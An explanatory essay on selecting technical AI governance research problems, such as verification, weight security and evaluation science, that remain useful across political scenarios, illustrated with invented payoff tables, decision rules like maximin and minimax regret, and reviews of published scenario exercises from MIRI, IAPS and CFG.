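# Choosing technical AI governance problems that stay useful across political scenarios

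## Technical AI governance and the politics it depends on

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and procedures that governments, companies and other bodies use to decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and to enforce those decisions. Most of it is law, politics and economics, but part of it depends on scientific and engineering questions, such as whether an inspector can tell an AI training run from a climate simulation, or how strong the evidence is that a system is safe when a safety test finds no problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) calls this part technical AI governance and defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Work that directly makes AI systems safer or more capable falls outside the definition unless it also supports governance.

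Such work has three functions in their scheme. It can show where a government needs to step in. For example, researchers who track progress in AI video generation can predict how serious the deepfake problem will become. It can also help a government compare its options. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gives the example of a legislature that wants to regulate only a handful of the largest models. The legislature can't know how many models a given threshold would catch until someone works out how to count the computation that went into each one. Finally, technical work can provide ways to enforce rules and comply with them. Outside auditors often can only send a model questions and read its answers, so better test methods for them would make a safety requirement easier to enforce.

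Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid of targets and capacities. The four targets are the parts of an AI system that somebody might want to govern: data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, and deployment (real-world use). The capacities are things a government or other outsider might want to be able to do. Assessment, access, verification and security apply to each target separately, while operationalization (turning legal and ethical aims into technical requirements) and ecosystem monitoring (studying how AI development and its effects change) span all four. For example, checking that a developer trained a model on the dataset it named falls under verification of data, and preventing the theft of a model falls under security of models. The catalogue contains more than ninety example research questions, and its vocabulary is still in use. *The Foreign Policy AI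 Evaluation Gap* (2026), a workshop paper, maps the shortage of tests for AI in foreign-policy work onto the same six capacities.

None of these tools can govern AI by itself. In a talk with the same title as the 2024 paper, Bucknall (2024) described technical work as strictly in the service of political and other solutions. A method for locating chips does no good until a government or company has a reason to use it, and it may do harm if misused. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring large AI projects could also be used to spy on ordinary users. How much good a piece of research does once finished therefore depends on the political conditions at the time.

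### What there is to govern, and with what tools

Compute refers to the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and to the use of those chips. Governments take an interest in it because the largest models need so much of it, but controlling it is an imprecise way to regulate AI. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the export rules that the United States issued in October 2022, yet it could still do complex AI work, and it sold very well in China until Washington tightened the rules a year later. One open problem in the catalogue is to find which chip specifications matter for AI, so that a rule can cover only the chips that have them.

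A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and can run the copy beyond the reach of the rules that bind the developer.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft, by employees as well as outside hackers. It covers the locks on the data centre, the chips and the software. An attacker can also try to replicate a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, so guarding the file is not quite enough. Reuel and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because more capable models are more attractive to steal and wider use gives thieves more places to try.

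Verification means checking that a party to a rule or agreement is doing what it says. Unlike assessment, it starts from a claim. For example, an assessor tries to find out what data went into a model, while a verifier tests the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes checking a system that the verifier controls from checking one that somebody else controls. Treaty verification, in which one state checks another's compliance with an agreement, is the second kind, which is harder because the other state runs the system and may have reasons to mislead.

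Two proposals show what the tools might look like. Trusted servers could locate a chip by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. To allow checks on a training run, the developer could save fingerprints of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the training. A neutral computing cluster that both sides trust could then test whether the recorded training would have produced those weights. Randomness in training makes the comparison difficult, and somebody still has to build such a cluster.

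Monitoring is ongoing observation of compute, models and AI projects by governments or other outsiders. Unlike verification, it doesn't require a promise to check against. Cloud companies already collect general data about their customers' workloads, but it is unclear whether they could use it to recognise a very large training run without inspecting customers' private information. A customer could also try to hide a run by adding noise to the pattern or splitting the job between several accounts and providers. Voluntary disclosures are a poor substitute for monitoring. Bucknall cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on their disclosures, where the average score was 89% for the capabilities of models and 15% for their impacts. He suspects that the low score for impacts is partly because developers lack the means to measure them.

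Evaluation science studies how to measure what AI models can do and tend to do, and how far to trust the measurements. Nobody can test a model on every input. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 text fragments, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different inputs of twenty fragments each, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Evaluators therefore test a sample, and their results give only a lower bound on what a model might do. If a model doesn't show a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. Scores can also be hard to interpret. MMLU, a well-known question-answering test, is supposed to measure knowledge and understanding, but Reuel and colleagues doubt that correct answers are a clear sign of understanding.

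### Three scenarios and a common claim

A political scenario is a possible state of AI politics that analysts use to test plans, not a forecast. Three simplified scenarios are enough to start with. Under cooperation, rival states make binding agreements, for instance to limit the size of training runs. In a race, they compete without agreements. Under domestic regulation, a country or a bloc such as the European Union places legal duties on the companies under its jurisdiction.

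*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) divides the possibilities differently, by how much political will each plan requires. The plans address the danger that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. The most demanding plan assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In less demanding plans, one company uses a head start of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. Grading plans by political will is useful, but it doesn't show which institution would use a given tool, as the three simplified scenarios do.

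People often claim that each kind of technical governance work suits one political scenario. On this view, verification is useful only under cooperation, because without an agreement there is no compliance to check. Weight security and monitoring are useful in a race, when a rival has strong reason to steal a model and each side wants to know what the other is building. Evaluation science is useful under domestic regulation, because a law can require domestic companies, but not foreign rivals, to submit their models to tests.

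Trager's argument for verification supports the claim less than it first seems to. Suppose that several competing developers each choose a balance between performance and safety, and a researcher then finds a way to make systems safer at every level of performance. The developers may use the improvement to push performance further, which would leave the world with higher-performing systems and little of the extra safety. If each could check that the others were holding back, they could all keep the safety gain. This checking is valuable because the developers are competing, and the argument would work equally well if they were companies in the same city rather than states.

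The scenarios also overlap in other ways. Reuel and colleagues say verification can be used to check compliance with ordinary regulation as well as international rules. Rivals can cooperate in some areas and not others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that the risks and benefits of working with a rival depend on the technical area.

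Whether the claim is true affects where a good deal of money and effort should go. If it is true, choosing a research problem means betting on a political forecast, and a funder who expects a race should drop verification altogether. If it is false, or true only of some tools, a researcher can look for problems that are worth solving under several kinds of politics and worry less about the forecast.

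The world of December 2026 contains parts of all three scenarios. In November the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as their countries compete for supremacy in AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models.

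### Why the choice is hard

Lead time is the time from starting work on a tool to having it ready for use, and in this field it can take years. Proof-of-learning, for example, is meant to let a developer show that it did the computation needed to train a given model, which would help settle a dispute over a stolen one. Reuel and colleagues recount that computer scientists formalised the idea in 2021, and that over the next two years others showed that a cheat could produce false proofs with little computation. A 2023 protocol countered some of the attacks, but its inventors tested it only on language models and only against one attack at a time. In the 2025 journal version of Reuel and colleagues' catalogue, four years after the idea was formalised, a proof that could withstand determined cheating was still an open problem. One case doesn't give a typical lead time, and evaluation methods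 may well take less.

Politics can move much faster. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a communication channel for AI incidents after what ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes as weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. President Trump, who agreed to the channel, had escalated a trade war with China only the year before, as Wu notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Less than two months after the announcement, he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Anyone who had chosen a research project to suit the politics of one of those months would have had to defend it under different political conditions almost at once.

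A policy window is a short period in which a government is willing to adopt a measure it would normally reject. If a window stays open for three months and a tool takes three years to build, only a team that started years before the window opened will have the tool ready in time. Waiting for the next window may not help. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a grave danger, warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the ability to slow or stop AI development even if they want to.

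One response is to follow policy demand, meaning what governments and legislators are asking technical experts for now. Bucknall argues that experts need this signal, and that policymakers have to explain what they are trying to achieve, review the options experts offer, and then give them a clearer brief. His example of what can go wrong is watermarking, which hides a machine-readable mark in AI-generated content. It was very popular in policy circles a few years ago, although nobody was sure that a watermark could survive attempts to remove it, and a little rewording might be enough to remove one from text. Demand shows that somebody would use a tool, but not that anyone can build it or that the same people will still want it when it is ready.

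Finally, few people can do the work. Reuel and colleagues sort their open problems by the reader's training, and the problem of verifying what a cluster of chips has computed appears under five of their seven headings: machine learning theory, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering and software engineering. A usable tool probably needs most of those skills in one team. Such teams are hard to assemble, and if one spends four years on a problem but the political conditions for using its work never arise, it has lost time it could have spent on other problems on the list.

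## What it means for a research problem to stay useful

A research problem is robust if solving it would be useful enough in every political scenario considered, even if it might not be the best choice in any of them. A team about to spend four years on a problem will want a robust one, because the politics may change before the work is done. The term comes from decision analysis. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls a strategy robust if it "performs reasonably well compared to the alternatives" in many different plausible futures.

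Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as enough. One way is to set a floor, the minimum amount of good that the finished research must do in every scenario. Another is to limit regret, which is how much more good the best project for the scenario that occurs would have done than the project chosen. A floor excludes work that would be nearly worthless in some scenario. A limit on regret also excludes work that does some good when another project would have done far more, and it is closer to what the RAND definition means by "compared to the alternatives".

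A project can have a high expected value without being robust if it is extremely useful in one likely scenario and almost useless in the others. A robust project doesn't have to be the best one in every scenario, and there is little reason to expect any project to be, since the tools do such different jobs.

Research that is vaguely relevant to many political scenarios can still be of little use in all of them. A general survey of AI policy would have some bearing on international cooperation, an AI race and domestic regulation, but it would help little in any of them unless it let somebody do something they couldn't do before.

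### An example with invented payoffs

The payoffs below are invented. They follow a mild version of the common claim that each kind of work suits one political scenario, in which every project still does at least a little good in the other scenarios.

| Project (invented payoffs) | Cooperation | Race | Domestic regulation | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
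| Weight security | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 8 |
| Evaluation science | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

A project's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each scenario, each multiplied by the probability of that scenario. If the three scenarios are equally likely, this is the average payoff, and evaluation science has the highest, at 6.

Maximin chooses the project with the best worst case, without using probabilities. Here it chooses weight security, which scores at least 4 in every scenario. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Abraham Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's theory of games, with nature as the opponent. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, also treated nature as the opponent and used axioms to study the criteria for making such choices.

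Minimax regret also does without probabilities, but it compares projects with one another. First find the best payoff in each scenario, which is 12 under cooperation and 8 in each of the others. Then subtract each project's payoff from the best one. Lempert and colleagues write this, for strategy *j* in future *f*, as

Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over all *j′* of Performance(*j′*, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*).

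Verification has regrets of 0, 7 and 6, weight security 8, 0 and 4, and evaluation science 5, 5 and 0. The rule is to choose the project with the smallest maximum regret, which is again evaluation science.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, proposed this version of Wald's rule, although he preferred the word "loss". He thought "regret" was charged with emotion and wrongly suggested that people always find out what they missed. In research they often don't, because nobody can observe what an unbuilt tool would have done. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and grant-makers are in much the same position.

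The slides also describe Leonid Hurwicz's compromise, which takes a weighted average of each project's best and worst payoffs, using a coefficient of optimism between 0 and 1. In the example, a coefficient above 3/7 favours verification and a lower one favours weight security. Evaluation science never wins because its average depends on doing well in two of the three scenarios, and the rule leaves out any payoff between the best and the worst.

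Whether a project is robust depends on the standard used. Evaluation science and weight security are both robust with a floor of 3, but only evaluation science is robust with a regret limit of 5. No project in the table meets a floor of 5. Anyone who calls a problem robust should therefore be ready to state the standard as well as the list of scenarios.

### What the rules are sensitive to

Equal odds depend on how an analyst divides up the future, so they aren't a neutral starting point. Suppose the analyst splits the race scenario into a commercial race and a military one, with the same payoffs in each, and gives all four scenarios equal odds. Weight security now averages 6 and evaluation science 5.25, so the recommendation changes even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the world.

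Lempert and colleagues advise that analysts who use probabilities ask how different these would need to be to change the conclusion. Let *p* be the probability of cooperation, and let the other two scenarios share the rest equally. The expected value of verification is then 12*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), and that of evaluation science is 7*p* + 5.5(1 − *p*). Verification is the better choice when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. When *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%, weight security has a higher expected value than evaluation science. The same is true when the probability of a race is above 7/17, or about 41%, and the other two scenarios share the rest equally.

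These thresholds make the forecasting question easier. Two funders who put the chance of cooperation at 20% and 40% can still support the same project, provided each thinks the other two scenarios are equally likely. But funders still need some forecasts. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to risks from AI, expects that most strategies will work in only some scenarios, and that planners will then have to judge which scenarios are likelier.

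Maximin ignores such judgments. In the example, it selects weight security even when cooperation is 99% certain and verification would therefore almost surely do three times as much good. Savage illustrates the problem with a ladder that might be defective. Throwing it away and buying another loses 1 unit. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Somebody who wants only to limit the worst possible result will throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound.

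Maximin also depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. For example, we could add a fourth scenario in which one government controls all advanced AI and uses it to stay in power, with illustrative payoffs of 3 for verification, −2 for weight security and 2 for evaluation science. A negative payoff means that the work leaves the world worse off than if nobody had done it, for instance because it helps that government keep its monopoly. Maximin would now select evaluation science, whose worst payoff is 2, compared with 1 for verification and −2 for weight security. The result would be the same even if the fourth scenario were very unlikely.

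Weight security would have lost its place with any payoff below 2 in the new scenario, even a positive one. When every payoff is positive, any of the projects is better than doing nothing, but if weight security's payoff can be negative, a funder who follows maximin would rather fund nothing than fund weight security.

Adding the fourth scenario doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, because the largest regrets are still 7, 8 and 5. The rule's weakness is that its ranking of two projects can depend on which others are on the list. With the original three scenarios, adding a monitoring project with payoffs of 2 under cooperation, 12 in a race and 1 under domestic regulation raises the best payoff in a race to 12. The largest regret of evaluation science then rises to 9, while that of weight security stays at 8, so weight security becomes the choice. Monitoring has a largest regret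 of 10 and would not be chosen, but adding it reverses the order of the other two. Savage discusses this objection, which he credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff, and compares it to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher has geese.

Savage didn't think that this ruined minimax regret, because he had only ever considered it "at best a rule of thumb". He found it most acceptable when the recommended act's largest regret is quite small compared with those of serious alternatives. A person can then set aside a disagreement about probabilities, because little is at risk. The example hardly meets this condition, since a largest regret of 5 is only slightly lower than 7 or 8, and it is a lot to give up when the best payoffs are 8 and 12. Minimax regret therefore gives evaluation science only mild support here.

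### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed a fuller method for problems like these, called robust decision making. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the relevant system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them.

The future of AI governance seems deeply uncertain. Convergence Analysis points to a large survey in which AI experts disagreed widely and gave different answers when the wording of a question changed. In a separate tournament, experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. Both exercises were about AI itself. Forecasts of AI politics are subject to the same uncertainty and also depend on how governments behave.

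An analysis begins with four lists: the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success, and the possible relationships among them. A computer then runs each strategy through hundreds to millions of simulated futures and calculates its regret in each. The analysts search for futures in which a promising strategy does badly, revise or replace the strategy, and search again. At the end they should have a strategy with small regret over a wide range of futures and a description of the futures in which it fails.

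Because the simulation has a different purpose from a forecast, it should include different futures. A forecaster tries to leave out unlikely futures, but Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible ones than omit one that might matter. An omission can hide a strategy's weakness, whereas analysts can inspect an implausible future later and remove it. Lempert and colleagues also judge results by several sets of values, so that a strategy has to be acceptable to people who want different things.

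They demonstrated the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed near-term strategies they tried, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", was robust. Adaptive strategies, which set out in advance how to respond to new information, did better.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) gives a smaller and clearer example of the method, comparing mixes of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The original analysis tested four policies in 1,611 simulated futures. All of these reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their mid-twenty-first-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best where climate damage was small and new technology spread fairly easily. In the other futures, a combination of taxes and subsidies did best. The combination was also the safer choice, because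 it was only slightly worse where taxes alone did best and was better by a larger margin elsewhere. While the researchers wrote up the result, a search program kept looking for plausible futures that would contradict it and found none.

Several writers have applied this thinking to AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes robust decision making as an alternative to contested forecasts. It argues that relying on such forecasts leads people either to do nothing, because they can't agree on assumptions, or to commit to a plan that fails when events turn out differently. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for rules that hold up across several paths of AI progress. After running 43 sessions of a strategy game about AI, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming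 of AI Race Dynamics* that governance proposals need to suit a wide range of events. They report the impressions of the game's own facilitators, not a test of any proposal.

All three concern policies and institutions, which are easier to adapt than research. A law can include a date for its own review, but a half-built verification protocol is harder to adjust. If its expected use disappears, the team can only finish it anyway, find another use or drop it. Other possible uses are therefore worth considering at the start, as part of the project's option value, which is economists' term for the value of being able to act later.

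A team can borrow the search for failures without using a computer, because the table has only nine payoffs. Evaluation science does worst in a race, where it scores only 3, so a team drawn to it should ask what would make its work useless there and whether a different research question would help. Directing the search this way makes sense because there are far too many possible scenarios to consider one by one. Convergence Analysis describes one project that combined fourteen features of the future and arrived at more than 15 million scenarios.

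Minimax regret can also help people who will never agree on a forecast. Suppose a foundation has three trustees, each certain of a different scenario. Evaluation science has a regret of at most 5 in any trustee's scenario, while each of the other two projects has a regret of 7 or 8 in at least one. Savage develops minimax regret as a rule for groups in this way, then criticises it as "flagrantly undemocratic", because a view held by one member counts for as much as a view held by twenty. Members could also lie about their opinions to influence the result. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid these faults by having the group explore the futures together, so that everybody can see which expectations and values would make a strategy look bad.

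### From one project to a field

So far the choice has been between whole projects, but a funder can also divide a budget between them. That makes it unnecessary to flip a coin, which Savage describes as a third option for a person who can't choose between two detective stories.

If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, a funder can give 8/19 of the budget to verification, 7/19 to weight security and 4/19 to evaluation science. The regret is then 4 in every scenario, which is lower than the maximum regret of any single project. If the scenarios are equally likely, the split has an expected value of 5.33, which is 0.67 less than the 6 expected from funding evaluation science alone. Verification and weight security get most of the money, though each looked risky by itself, because each does best where the other does badly.

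In practice payoffs probably don't rise in proportion to spending. The first team on a problem can take the most promising approach, and later teams' work overlaps with theirs. Suppose each further team on a problem adds half as much as the one before, and payoffs from different problems add up. At equal odds, the first team should take evaluation science, for a gain of 6. A second team would add only 3 there, so it should take weight security and add 5.33. The third should take verification, which adds 5. The fourth should join the first on evaluation science.

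| Three teams (invented payoffs) | Cooperation | Race | Domestic regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each problem | 23 | 12 | 14 |
| All on evaluation science | 12.25 | 5.25 | 14 |
| Best arrangement for that scenario | 25 | 15 | 16 |

Three teams that all follow the advice to pick the most robust project do far worse than three specialised teams under cooperation and in a race, and no better in any other scenario. The specialised teams fall at most 3 short of the best possible arrangement in every scenario, so they come much closer to meeting Savage's condition for relying on minimax regret than any single project did.

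A portfolio can be robust even if its individual projects are not. The verification team's work in this field isn't robust on its own, because in a race the team will have spent years on something with a payoff of 1. The team has still made the right choice given what the other teams are doing, but a funder who judged each grant separately might have refused to support it. A portfolio can also lack robustness when its projects are each robust but share a weakness.

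The sums leave out how projects affect one another, which could matter a lot. For example, a verifier may need secure hardware before it can trust a measurement. If so, weight security would make verification more valuable, and funding only one would waste part of its value.

An individual researcher usually enters a field where others are already working, so the choice of problem also depends on neglectedness, or how little effort others are putting into a problem. If one team is studying evaluation science and nobody is working on anything else, a newcomer at equal odds adds 3 by joining it and 5.33 by working on weight security. A list of robust problems can therefore go out of date just because people act on it.

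Personal skill can matter even more. A hardware engineer might be twice as productive in weight security as the table assumes, but only average at evaluation science. The engineer's payoffs would then be 8, 16 and 8 for weight security, and 7, 3 and 8 for evaluation science. Weight security is at least as good in every scenario, so the engineer doesn't need a political forecast to choose between the two. If the scenarios are equally likely, a cryptographer who is more than 20% better than average at verification should prefer it to an average contribution to evaluation science. Most people can judge their own abilities, though imperfectly, better than they can predict US-China relations four years from now.

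### Three objections

One objection is that robust choices are mediocre. If each scenario has a different best project, a researcher who wants one that is useful in all of them may end up with work that isn't the best choice in any. This objection has some merit. Suppose cooperation has a 60% chance and the other scenarios 20% each. Verification then has an expected value of 7.8, which is 1.4 more than evaluation science, the robust choice, at 6.4. Someone with good grounds for the 60% estimate should choose verification.

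The complaint applies most strongly to maximin. An unambitious project that scores 4.5 in every scenario would win under that rule, because its worst case is better than weight security's 4. But its largest regret is 7.5, and at equal odds it has the lowest expected value of any project. Comparing each project with its alternatives screens out such work. A field can be robust while its members specialise, so wanting robustness is no reason for every researcher to look for a compromise.

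Other critics would bet on the scenario with the highest stakes. They argue that if a catastrophe is most likely in a race, work that helps in a race should come first, and how projects fare in easier scenarios hardly matters. But the payoffs should already include the stakes, since a tool that helps to prevent a catastrophe does more good than one that prevents a nuisance. If the table has left this out, a reader can multiply the race payoffs by whatever factor seems right. At equal odds, any factor above 1.4 makes weight security the best choice, so the critics may well be right about this example.

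But high stakes don't guarantee a high payoff, because research could make very little difference in the most dangerous scenario if governments have no interest in using the results. Tripling verification's race payoff of 1 to account for higher stakes gives only 3. Probability matters too, because a scenario with three times the stakes but a quarter of the chance deserves less weight, other things being equal.

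Lempert and colleagues concede that robustness suits some people better than others. An entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal to become rich may care only about the few futures in which huge gains are possible, and count missing that chance as failure. A researcher who expects a disaster unless something unusual happens is in a similar position, because a project that does moderately well in every scenario may still fail to prevent it. Gambling on one scenario can be reasonable for such a researcher, but it is still worth writing down how much more that scenario matters than the others, so that other people can see what the gamble depends on.

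The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Nobody knows that verification would be worth 12 under cooperation and 1 in a race, and doing arithmetic with invented numbers doesn't make them accurate. The example's ranking is also fragile, because evaluation science beats weight security by only two points in total across the three scenarios. If evaluation science scored 1 in a race instead of 3, the two would tie when the scenarios are equally likely. Lempert and colleagues describe a second way to measure regret, as a share of the best payoff available in the scenario, so that a shortfall of $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. By this measure, evaluation science and weight security have nearly equal largest regrets, at 62.5% and 66.7%.

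Rough payoff estimates are useful for finding out which disagreements matter, as long as nobody mistakes them for findings. Someone who prefers verification without writing down its payoffs is still making assumptions about them, and nobody else can check those assumptions. When the payoffs are written down, a reader who thinks one is wrong can change it and see whether the choice changes. If the choice stays the same under all the payoffs that informed people consider reasonable, the imprecision does little harm. If it changes, they know which payoff to investigate.

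In this example, the payoffs most worth investigating are verification's payoffs outside cooperation. The table puts them at 1 in a race and 2 under domestic regulation, based on the common claim that verification is of little use without a treaty. If that claim is wrong and both should be 5, verification has an expected value of 7.33 at equal odds, a worst case of 5 and a largest regret of 3, and all three rules select it.

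## What scenario exercises have recommended

Several groups have published judgments that could replace invented payoffs. Each group described possible futures for AI, listed research questions or policies, and judged which of them would help in which future. The judgments are coarse, and some of the judges have strong views about what ought to happen. But they were assessing real proposals, so their answers test the common claim better than numbers chosen to illustrate a decision rule. Two of the exercises also bear on how useful verification would be without a treaty.

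### Scenarios and strategic visions

Published exercises often mix scenarios with strategic visions. A scenario describes what happens in the world, while a strategic vision describes what somebody wants to bring about, such as a global halt to AI development or American dominance of it. A measure that does well across scenarios is robust, whereas people with different aims can all support a measure that does well across visions.

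It is worth knowing both whether people with different visions want a proposal and whether it would work in different scenarios, but a proposal can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, people with every kind of vision might want a shared database of AI accidents, but it would achieve little if companies refused to report to it.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. It leaves out anything the British government itself might do, so that officials can add a policy to each future and see how well it would work.

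Earlier work in AI governance was more about visions of what the field should do. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* set out fifteen of them and the assumptions behind them. In December 2024, Convergence Analysis compared three strategies. Cooperative Development relies on national and international regulation. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and tries to outpace everyone else. A Global Moratorium pauses the most advanced work.

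Convergence Analysis judged these strategies under different assumptions about how soon AI could replace a human remote worker and how hard it would be to give such AI the goals its developers intend. Cooperative Development did best when there was plenty of time, and Strategic Advantage when time was short and the technical problem fairly easy. A moratorium did best when the problem was very hard, unless there was a lot of time. The comparison separates each strategy from the conditions it might face, but those conditions are technical, not political. The strategies are also too broad for a researcher to work out which tool to build.

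### The MIRI agenda

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closest to sorting research by political future. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their agenda lists about 400 research questions, some technical and some about law or institutions. It has four main scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
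- **US National Project:** the American government races to develop advanced AI and to gain control over AI worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little government intervention, much as they did in May 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects.

At least two of these scenarios are also futures that some people want. Barnett and Scher call the halt their desired strategy, and they took the National Project from people who have argued for something like it. Light-Touch is closer to a plain description of the world, although it also has advocates.

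Barnett and Scher rate eighteen priorities, most of them single questions, by whether an answer would be very or moderately helpful in each scenario. Eleven of the eighteen appear below in shortened form. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Research question | Halt | National Project | Light-Touch | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response plans | Very | Very | Very | Moderately |
| Security for algorithmic secrets | Very | Very | Moderately | Very |
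| Trends in the compute that leading AI systems need | Very | Very | Moderately | Moderately |
| Shared understanding of AI risks and support for an off switch | Very | Moderately | Moderately | Moderately |
| Measuring the US lead | Moderately | Very | Moderately | Moderately |
| Forecasting model capabilities | Moderately | Moderately | Moderately | Moderately |
| Safety plans for AI projects | Moderately | Very | Very | – |
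| Monitoring compute that governments know about | Very | Moderately | – | Moderately |
| Whether governments can control AI through compute | Very | Very | – | – |
| Coordinating domestic AI companies | Moderately | – | Very | – |
| How the National Project would realise that its strategy is too dangerous | – | Very | – | – |

The marks give little support to a strict version of the common claim. Only the last of the eighteen questions in the table helps in just one scenario, while six help in all four. None is very helpful in all four. The closest are emergency response plans and security for algorithmic secrets (the unpublished methods behind a company's models), which are both very helpful in three scenarios and moderately helpful in the fourth. Minimax regret ranks the six equally, because each falls at most one grade short of the best in every scenario.

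A halt and a National Project both require governments to stop advanced AI from spreading and to find out what other countries' AI can do, so Barnett and Scher expect much of the research for one to help the other.

Monitoring known compute is the closest item in the table to treaty verification, since its main purpose is to check that nobody is breaking a halt. Barnett and Scher consider it most helpful under a halt, as the common claim would predict, but still moderately helpful in the two scenarios where great powers compete. In the earlier example, this would make verification's payoff lower in a race than under cooperation, but probably not as low as 1 against 12.

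### How the authors' preference may colour the marks

Barnett and Scher believe a halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and they call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control over AI, misuse and war, and as medium-risk for locking in a bad regime. They rate every other scenario as high-risk on at least one of these. MIRI's *Summary* (April 2026) restated the conclusion.

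Of the eighteen questions, sixteen are marked for the National Project, fifteen for a halt, ten for Threat of Sabotage and nine for Light-Touch, so this preference didn't simply inflate the count for a halt. The last two counts are probably low mostly because Barnett and Scher spent less time on those scenarios, which they thought weren't stable or safe enough. Someone who expected Light-Touch to last would have started with other questions and might have found more that help in that scenario.

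The preference may matter more in deciding what "helpful" means. Many of the agenda's questions about Light-Touch are about how to leave it, either for a halt or for a National Project, and part of the work on the National Project is about how to abandon it. An answer can therefore count as helpful in a scenario because it would help the world leave that scenario. A reader who doesn't want to leave might rate the same question lower.

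A high mark for research on a measure also doesn't mean that more of the measure is better. Security for algorithmic secrets has the top mark under Threat of Sabotage, but that scenario depends on security being loose enough for rivals to see and disrupt each other's work. Research could be very helpful there by showing how much security is too much. Security for model weights has its own part in the agenda but isn't among the eighteen priorities, so the marks for algorithmic secrets are only indirect evidence about it.

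### Nine visions and one point of agreement

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine visions of how to get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. The visions differ in how large a part governments play, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers relate to one another. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of an AI governance course, maps such visions along two axes: private or government control, and centralised or distributed development.

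Delaney and colleagues rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war resulting from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They describe these ratings as subjective. They also identify "cruxes", factual uncertainties such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between states. People's views on these cruxes help determine which vision they prefer, and that vision shapes their policy priorities.

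Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of the visions, since people who want one government project and people who want many private ones both have reason to fear theft. Widening the American lead over China is more divisive. It appeals to people who want the United States in charge, but looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

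A researcher can use this result to judge who would support a tool, including after a change of government. It is weaker evidence that the tool would be useful. Almost everyone may agree that developers should have better cybersecurity, but a developer in a close race might still refuse the delays it brings.

### Twenty policies for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used five scenarios to choose policies in *AI Preparedness*. In Plateau, AI progress meets diminishing returns. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own development. Only Arms Race and Diplomacy are mainly about relations between states.

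CFG staff wrote the scenarios, with feedback from a group of outside experts. According to CFG's *The future of AI*, the organization chose them partly because they were plausible and partly because they were varied, thought-provoking starting points for planning.

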